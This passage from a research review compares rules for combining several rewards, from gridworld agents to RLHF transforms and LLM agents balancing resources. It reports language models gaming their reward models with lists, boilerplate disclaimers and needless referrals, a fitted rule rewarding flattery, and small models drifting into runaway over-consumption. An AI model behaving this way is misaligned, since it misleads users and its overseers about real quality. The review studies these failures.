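(The text of the paper gives 5 better and 2 worse for the last row, but its table marks 6 and 2.) SFELLA was better more often than it was worse, which gives the abstract some support. But its advantage was most frequent at the original scale, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion. The hypothesis was about rescaled alignment rewards, where half the comparisons showed no significant difference. After training, the thresholded agent was more robust than SFELLA to changes in the task reward. Both did badly in most tasks when the alignment reward shrank to a hundredth of its original size.

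Very large alignment rewards caused a different problem for SFELLA. When one dropped bottle counts as −100, the exponential penalty is about 10⁴³. SFELLA's average score during learning in Breakable Bottles fell to −3.5, although it still scored 36 once trained.

Smith and colleagues say little about another result in the same tables. With the alignment reward multiplied by 100, the plain weighted sum scored 36, 43, 40 and 43.6 on the four tasks after training, within 0.1 of the best score on each. Its average score during learning was also higher on every task than the thresholded agent's at the original scale. So a weighted sum with a heavy weight on alignment would have been good enough in these tasks, where the task reward never exceeds 50.

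The performance score also favours a weighted sum, because it is itself a weighted sum, with large weights on damage. Malerba and Mannion explain that the scores of agents with different utility functions can't be compared directly, because each function defines success only for the agent that has it. A separate score makes comparison possible, but somebody has to choose its weights.

### Rounding the values

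Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded agent in Breakable Bottles. They suspected that a smooth curve helps because the agent can detect every small change, while a threshold hides most of them. To test this, they rounded one objective's values to the nearest multiple of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 before applying the transform, which turns the smooth curve into a staircase.

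In Breakable Bottles, coarser rounding of alignment lowered SFELLA's learning average from 6.6 with steps of 0.01 to 4.1 with steps of 1 and 1.4 with steps of 100. With steps of 100, the penalty for a dropped bottle rounds to zero, so the agent gets no signal of the harm, and it scored almost the same as the weighted sum. Rounding the task reward to steps of 1 made little difference (6.4), but steps of 100 brought the average down to −40, probably because no task reward exceeds 50, so every gain rounds to zero and the agent has no reason to finish.

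In Unbreakable Bottles, rounding alignment to steps of 1 raised the score slightly, from 27.9 to 28.8. A dropped bottle does no lasting harm there, and an agent that ignores the small risk finishes sooner.

The Sokoban results are hard to use. The researchers picked the reward scaling that had worked best for SFELLA so far, but with it SFELLA averaged about −18 even with the finest rounding, worse than its −10.3 without rescaling.

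The experiment shows that losing information slows learning, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. Unlike a staircase, a threshold has a single step, which a designer can put in the right place. Smith and colleagues fixed the position of their steps at zero and expect that tuning it would have recovered some of the loss.

### A growing reward for gold

The most direct test of non-dominance adds a gold tile to the food and drink world. Gold never drains, so the agent can gain it but can't run short of it. Each step on the gold tile reduces drink by 0.09 and food by 0.018, a total of 0.108.

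At first the tile gave 0.1 gold per step. Both agents spent about four of the last 5,000 steps on it, although the researchers had expected SFELLA to collect more gold than MORE. Both transforms have a slope of 1 at zero, so a first step on gold adds at most 0.1 to the score and subtracts about 0.108, which gave neither agent a reason to go there. The few visits may have been random moves, which the agents still made occasionally to explore.

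The researchers then doubled the reward repeatedly, up to 1.6, or 16 times the food reward, with ten runs at each value. At 1.6, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and MORE spent 40. MORE's visits peaked when the tile gave 0.2 to 0.4 and became rarer as it gave more. SFELLA's visits kept increasing, but hardly at all between 0.8 and 1.6. (The paper gives SFELLA's lead at 1.6 as 413.4 units of gold. That number equals 258.4 visits times 1.6, so it looks like SFELLA's total, and the lead would be about 349.)

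A short calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose the agent keeps count of its gold over some period, each step on the tile gives v, and each costs c = 0.108. After n steps on gold, one more adds about ve⁻ᵛⁿ under MORE and v/(1 + vn) under SFELLA. The agent stops when that gain has fallen to c, which gives

n = ln(v/c)/v for MORE, and n = 1/c − 1/v for SFELLA.

| Gold per step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
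|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on gold per period, MORE | 0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Steps on gold per period, SFELLA | 0 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

The calculated number of steps MORE spends on gold is highest when v is e times c, or about 0.29, which is within the range where the researchers saw the peak. When v is 1.6, the calculation gives SFELLA 5.1 times as many steps on gold as MORE, and the measured ratio was 6.5. The calculation ignores walking time and the growing urgency of hunger and thirst, so a closer match would be a coincidence.

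Under a cap, the agent collects a roughly fixed amount of gold and then stops. A richer tile lets it reach that amount in fewer steps, so it spends less time there. With a logarithm, the amount of gold keeps rising as the tile gets richer, while the share of time the agent spends there levels off. Smith and colleagues wondered whether SFELLA's visits would also start to fall at still higher rewards. The formula implies they would not, since n approaches 1/c from below as v grows.

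Both rules kept the agent from spending all its time on gold. Once the tile gives 0.2, a weighted-sum agent would gain 0.2 and lose 0.108 on each step, far more than it could get from food or drink, so it would never leave. Compared with never leaving, 258 steps and 40 steps are similar outcomes. For a reward that builds up in small amounts, letting its influence fade seems to be enough to preserve time for the other objectives.

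SFELLA's loss curve did not fully protect food and drink. At the highest gold value, the agent gained about 83 units of gold per 1,000 steps, while food and drink each fell by about 2. Smith and colleagues consider this a small loss for a large gain, which is true if the objectives are simply added together. But food and drink were getting steadily worse. The penalty stayed small because the agent's record of past rewards faded by 1% at every step, so a steady loss of 0.002 per step added up to only 0.2, where SFELLA's penalty is still nearly linear. If the record never faded, the deficit would reach 10 after 5,000 steps, and the penalty would be about 22,000 points. The protection therefore depended on how fast the record faded, which is a separate setting from the loss curve.

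The gold world also can't test the case in which caps matter most. A cap differs sharply from a logarithm when an enormous gain comes with a serious loss, but here the largest gain in a step was 1.6 and the largest loss was 0.09. The agent could get hungry but not starve, and it could not discover a new, more destructive way to get gold. Three objectives are also too few to produce decision paralysis, and Smith and colleagues describe the experiment as a start on handling more objectives.

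### Needs with targets, and rewards after training

In the gold world, more food is always better, whereas *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) uses a gridworld in which each need has a target level. Several resources overlap on the map, each most plentiful around its own centre, and the agent sees only the three-by-three block of tiles around it. Its internal levels rise with the resources on the tile it steps onto and fall over time. If it stays at a rich source of one resource, that level approaches its target while the others fall. As the title indicates, agents built from separate modules balanced their needs better. This result concerns how the agent learns, not the rule that combines its needs.

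Simulations also make one part of the problem look easier than it is. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that the memory a non-linear rule requires works only if the agent keeps receiving rewards after deployment. An ordinary agent doesn't need rewards after training, because it only has to look up the best action for its current situation. In the food and drink world, the simulation program supplies the rewards automatically at every step.

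Smith and colleagues left the record of past rewards out of the four side-effect tasks, where it had not improved performance, but kept it for food, drink and gold. A household robot that used such a record to balance its chores would need something in the house to keep scoring its dusting and laundry for as long as it worked there, and any error in those scores would affect what it did next.

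## What happens when language models must balance several rewards?

Designers of language models can mostly avoid this problem, because the model needs reward scores only during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. Developers can train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then add their scores. The language model writes answers and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

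Adding an answer's scores together can hide a very low one. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One answer gives full instructions for making a toxic gas and scores 8 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. Another gives a short warning and scores 2 on each. The dangerous answer has the higher total, 5 to 4, and gets the same reward in training as an answer that scores 2.5 on each.

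### A sum that works like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, looked for a way to transform rewards so that their sum favours answers that are good in every respect. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. Reward models usually assume that the probability of this preference is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's reward, r_ref is the reference answer's reward, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

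The next step uses a known result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength 1, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by eᵘ, where u is the reward used in training, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. To multiply by the probability that the answer is good, u has to be the logarithm of that probability. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability of being good on all of them is a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

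u = ln σ(r₁ − r_ref,₁) + … + ln σ(rₙ − r_ref,ₙ).

With both references at 0, the short warning has an 88% chance of being good on each property and a 78% chance of being good on both. The dangerous answer is almost certainly helpful but has only a 4.7% chance of counting as harmless, so its chance of being good on both is 4.7%, and making it more helpful can't raise that further.

Wang and colleagues compare two answers, one with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties and the other with chances of 45% and 99%. The untransformed rewards add up to about 4.4 for both answers, so training on their sum doesn't favour either. Training on the sum of the transformed rewards makes the balanced answer 1.8 times as likely relative to the other as it was before training. The transform also reduces the gain from improving an answer that is already very good. Going from a 99% to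 a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 10 under the untransformed reward, but only by about 1.01 under the transformed one.

The log-sigmoid transform is the logarithm of a probability, so it never rises above 0, which limits how much a high score on one property can add to the total. Far below the reference it is nearly a straight line, so it penalises bad answers much less steeply than ELA's exponential does. If two properties both start at the reference, each has a 50% chance of being good, and no gain on one can make up for a fall below 25% on the other. This protection weakens as properties are added. With ten properties at the reference, raising nine to near certainty would make up for letting the tenth fall to about 0.1%.

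Independence is a strong assumption. If a developer lists harmlessness twice under different names, the formula squares its probability, even though a response that is harmless under one name must be harmless under the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some assumption is unavoidable, because separate reward models contain no information about how the judgements interact.

They tested the rule on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, using reward models trained on chatbot answer comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, made fairly demanding by trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum did better than the baseline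 however far the trained model had moved from its starting point.

They also tested the rule without reinforcement learning, by sampling up to 191 answers and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The transformed sum also did best in this test, and the two rewards of the chosen answers were closer together. This is good evidence that the rule itself favours balance, because no training algorithm was involved. But the measure of success suits the rule, because it counts answers that pass a threshold on both properties, and in the sampling test that threshold was the same median that the transform used as its reference.

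The transform also made the model exploit its reward models less. When Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone on the raw reward, the model increasingly wrote its answers as lists. Training for harmlessness alone led it to advise people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The transform made both habits much less common, as one would expect if it gives little extra reward for raising a score that is already high.

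### The Inada conditions

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow their transform from economics. The Inada conditions describe how satisfaction depends on the amount of a good, such as bread:

1. More bread always adds some satisfaction.
2. Each further piece adds less than the one before.
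3. As the amount grows without limit, the value of another piece tends to zero.
4. As the amount falls to nothing, the value of another piece becomes infinite.

The third condition is fading influence. The fourth resembles soft conjunction, because it gives an almost exhausted good overwhelming priority.

A standard function that meets all four is U(C) = (C¹⁻ᵍ − 1)/(1 − g), where C is the amount of the good and g, a number above zero, sets how quickly further gains lose value. At g = 1 the formula becomes ln C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues build their transform from it by adding a threshold t, above which a reward counts as satisfactory, and a penalty factor b:

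f(r) = U(r − t + 1) if r is above t, and f(r) = b(r − t) otherwise.

After trying 24 settings, they chose g = 1, b = 2 and t = 0. These values make the transform ln(1 + r) for positive rewards, which is also SFELLA's formula for gains, and 2r for negative ones. They applied it only to the harmlessness reward and left the helpfulness reward unchanged, because they wanted a less harmful model that stayed equally helpful.

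This final rule is further from the Inada conditions than its name suggests. The slope stays at 2 however bad an answer gets, so the fourth condition no longer holds. Below the threshold, the rule is a weighted sum that counts harmlessness double. The short warning scores 3.1 and the dangerous answer scores 2, but the dangerous answer would win if its helpfulness rose above 9.1. Nothing limits the helpfulness reward, so the rule fails even the lenient reading of non-dominance for that objective. A value of g above 1 would have capped the gains from harmlessness, but the researchers tried only 0 and 1.

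They trained Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the transformed rewards and compared it with a copy trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. The reward models were also versions of Gemma 2B, trained on the Anthropic data that Wang and colleagues used. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the answers. Excluding ties, it rated the answer from the model trained on transformed rewards as more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so that model won 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost 11%.

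The baseline model often produced text that seems aimed at the reward models. When asked for ideas about food and culture, it offered good wishes and a smiley, then a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, whereas the model trained with the transform discussed community and belonging. However, the researchers selected these examples, and other results in the paper cast doubt on whether the transform's shape produced the gains.

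The table gives average scores on the test prompts. A tie counts as half a win, so 0.50 means no difference from the baseline.

| Change to the plain sum | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled penalty and logarithm, the chosen rule | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Doubled penalty only | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Logarithm only | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 3 points added to every helpfulness reward | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 point added to every harmlessness reward | 0.49 | 0.63 |

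The last two rows come from the search over settings. With g = 0 and b = 1, the formula reduces to r − t, so changing the threshold only adds a constant to every answer's reward and can't change which model is best. Yet adding 3 points to helpfulness produced nearly the same scores as the chosen rule, and the same win rates of 75% and 52%. The extra points may have disturbed the early part of training, or separate runs may turn out differently. In either case, a gain of this size doesn't show that the logarithm and the doubled penalty helped. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 don't settle the matter, because the limited number of test prompts alone would produce errors of about that size.

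The result for the logarithm alone is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The logarithm gives harmlessness the same weight as the plain sum does, or less, so the model should have become more helpful. Instead, its helpfulness score fell to 0.27, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that it had started to evade questions. They report that the method is somewhat sensitive to its settings. Several runs at each setting would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

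Wang and colleagues had already found a reason to distrust a fixed threshold. People compare answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predicted comparisons. A harmlessness score of 0 may so mean a safe answer to one question and a dangerous answer to another. When Wang and colleagues used 0 as the reference for every prompt, performance was worse than with the raw reward. Subtracting a separate reference for each prompt without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, so the log-sigmoid seems to need a meaningful zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see their single threshold as an advantage because it scales more easily.

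### Power means without retraining

Both methods require developers to train the model again whenever they change the rule. For a weighted sum, developers can avoid this retraining by training one model for each objective, raising each model's probability for an answer to the power of that objective's weight, and multiplying the results. This shortcut fails for power means with exponents below 1, so Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, turn the power mean into a series of weighted sums.

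The algorithm's target is the set of all reward combinations whose power mean reaches some level c. In each round, it estimates the model's average reward on every objective and finds the nearest point in the target set. The weights for the next round are proportional to the gaps between the two. Suppose the rule is the minimum and c is 0.5. If the model averages 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, the nearest acceptable point is (0.5, 0.5). The gaps are 0.2 and 0.4, so helpfulness gets two thirds of the weight. An objective that has reached its target gets no weight.

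Xiong and Singh prove that versions of the algorithm that learn from human comparisons approach the best achievable result. Their experiments used a version that needs less computation and mixes models trained in advance. They trained separate copies of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, then ran seven rounds, estimating average rewards from 100 samples.

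With an exponent of 1/2, they tested two pairs of objectives at five sets of weights each and measured how far the average rewards fell short of the target. Their method came closest in nine of the ten cases. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, its distance was 0.015, while the two methods based on weighted sums had distances of 0.078 and 0.103. For harmlessness and humour, it sometimes beat the better of those two by only 0.002 or 0.003. This measure favours their method, because the other two don't optimise for the target.

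Training a model directly on the power mean did much worse in most cases, with a distance of 1.314 in the equal-weights case. Power means can't handle negative rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced every negative reward with zero. They suspect this removed the training signal, since improving an answer from −2 to −1 no longer raised the reward.

Using the minimum as the aggregation rule, Xiong and Singh compared their method with another that trains for the worst-served objective. Their method had the higher minimum for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135), but the other had the higher minimum for harmlessness and humour (1.146 against 1.097). They describe their results as stable and better, which is fair only for the first pair.

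Their rule balances average rewards across prompts, while the other two transforms apply to each answer. A model could reach the target on both averages by giving half its users harmless but useless answers and the rest useful but harmful ones. Scoring each answer therefore seems better for safety.

### Does the choice of rule matter?

Williams compared seven aggregation rules in 2024 and found no clear difference between them. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, used in place of human judges, compared pairs of answers on twelve principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness. Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle and combined the models' scores by a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, an average with a penalty for variance, a low quantile, the median or the geometric mean.

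Every rule produced a better model than training on one general preference score, according to GPT-4-Turbo, but the differences between the rules were "indistinguishable from noise". Williams compared the rules with each other only on GPT-2-medium, which was a small model even in 2024. Before reinforcement learning, the combined scores also predicted human preferences about equally well under all the rules tested. Splitting one vague judgement into twelve specific ones therefore seems to have mattered more than how Williams combined them.

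This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Williams asked which answer was better overall, while Wang and colleagues counted answers that improved on both properties. A low score on one principle out of twelve may barely affect an overall judgement. Williams also found fairly strong correlations between some principles. When scores rise and fall together, choosing by the lowest score, the median or the average tends to give the same answer. The rules should differ most where objectives conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do.

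Williams set the weights in the weighted sum by fitting them to human preferences. People had tended to prefer the more flattering answers, so the principle of avoiding sycophancy received a negative weight and the fitted rule rewarded flattery. A developer can correct this by setting that weight to zero or above, though Williams reports that doing so slightly lowers agreement with the human data. None of the minimum-based rules would reverse an objective in this way, because they don't take their weights from the data.

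### When the model has to do the balancing

In all these experiments, a formula combines the rewards and the model is trained on the result. A model working as an agent may have to balance objectives itself, guided only by its instructions and the results of its actions. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with two small commercial models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a forum post about the same research, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that they wanted to check whether long-standing worries about runaway reinforcement-learning agents were still relevant.

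Each model had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step it received a few numbers, answered with one or two whole numbers, and saw the resulting rewards. It could also see the full history of the run. There were four kinds of task:

- **Harvesting a renewable resource.** The model picks potatoes, and the more it leaves, the more grow back.
- **One homeostatic objective.** The model eats to keep an internal level near its target while random changes push the level up or down.
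- **Two homeostatic objectives.** The model does the same for two independent levels.
- **Two unbounded objectives.** The model divides up to ten units per step between two totals, and each further unit of a total brings less reward than the one before.

Both models mostly succeeded with one homeostatic objective. With two, each model at some point pushed one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within about ten units of the target of 100 for long stretches of the first 40 steps, then consumed too much of one resource and finished with that level 227 units above the target. In another run, it raised its consumption five units at a time, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and finished 10,978 units too high. It should have consumed nothing until the level came down, as both models did when they had only one level to manage.

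With two unbounded objectives, the best plan is to equalize the totals and then split the ten units available at each step evenly. The totals start at 110 and 120, so both could reach 615 after 100 steps. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first objective from step 11 and finished with 1,076 and 154. If the reward were the logarithm of each total, one more unit of the neglected objective would then be worth about seven times as much as one more unit of the other. Some runs used instructions that explicitly described balancing as beneficial. The models did better with this hint, but GPT-4o mini still finished one such run with 125 and 1,105. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished another with a mild imbalance of 659 and 571.

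How often the models failed is unclear. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published the logs but no overall scores, since they wanted to describe kinds of failure rather than rank models. They write that the models succeeded throughout some runs, and in many others behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. In the abstract they write that the failures "emerge reliably", but in the discussion they write that performance "occasionally" degrades. The paper's tables show selected failures, so readers can't use them to tell which description is more accurate.

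### Repetition or maximisation?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations. One is self-imitation, in which the model continues the pattern of its recent answers instead of responding to the current numbers. Another is that models fall back on maximising when uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that training with weighted sums makes models neglect one objective, and that long, monotonous runs push a model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour. They present these as hypotheses and say their results describe behaviour, not its causes.

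Self-imitation fits several of the runs well. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku run, the first total was 14 behind after three steps. The model sensibly corrected this by giving it five, six, seven and eight units in turn, which brought the totals to 149 and 151. But it then gave nine and ten, as though continuing the number sequence, and stayed at ten. The steadily growing consumption in the GPT-4o mini run also looks like a number sequence. GPT-4o mini's lopsided run with the hint began differently, because the model moved towards the objective that was already ahead, but its answers also changed by one unit at a time until they reached the limit.

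A general drive to maximise explains the behaviour less well. In the homeostatic task the supply of both resources was unlimited, so a model with such a drive would have overconsumed both. GPT-4o mini overconsumed one but still managed the other carefully. At the last step of its most extreme run, the level of the second resource was six units too low, and the model consumed exactly six units to correct it, so it had not lost track of the numbers altogether. It was also not maximising its reward, although its behaviour looks like that of a "runaway optimiser". In both kinds of task, a model that maximised its reward would have kept the objectives in balance.

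The explanation based on weighted sums is even weaker. Under an equal-weight sum, every way of dividing ten units scores the same, so the rule favors neither returning to balance nor leaving it. It also doesn't explain why a model would eat far more than its target. The explanation further assumes that a habit of trading helpfulness against harmlessness in conversation carries over to counting potatoes, which nobody has shown here. Pihlakas and Kuriakose expect that training with concave functions would help. The studies of reward transforms don't test this, because they evaluated single replies, whereas these failures developed over many steps.

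Long, repetitive contexts can't fully explain the failures, because the runs with one homeostatic objective were just as long and repetitive and mostly went well. The models' context windows were also far from full when the failures began. But a second objective also adds numbers to every step and makes each decision harder, so repetition may cause failures only when a model has several things to keep track of.

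Researchers could test these explanations by showing a model only the current numbers, without the message history. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the models didn't strictly need the history to choose well. If the model stays balanced without it, self-imitation is the likely cause of the drift. If it still drifts, the problem is how it handles several objectives. Researchers could also replace the model's earlier answers with balanced ones and see whether it continues the pattern.

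The results are limited evidence about current systems because the models are old. Most of the work took place at a hackathon between 25 January and 2 February 2025, so by October 2026 both models are at least 20 months old. Neither was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Pihlakas and Kuriakose worry that reasoning models could be more prone to drift, because their training involves more reinforcement learning and they sometimes go over the same task repeatedly in their reasoning. But a reasoning model might also notice that a level was 200 units too high and stop eating.
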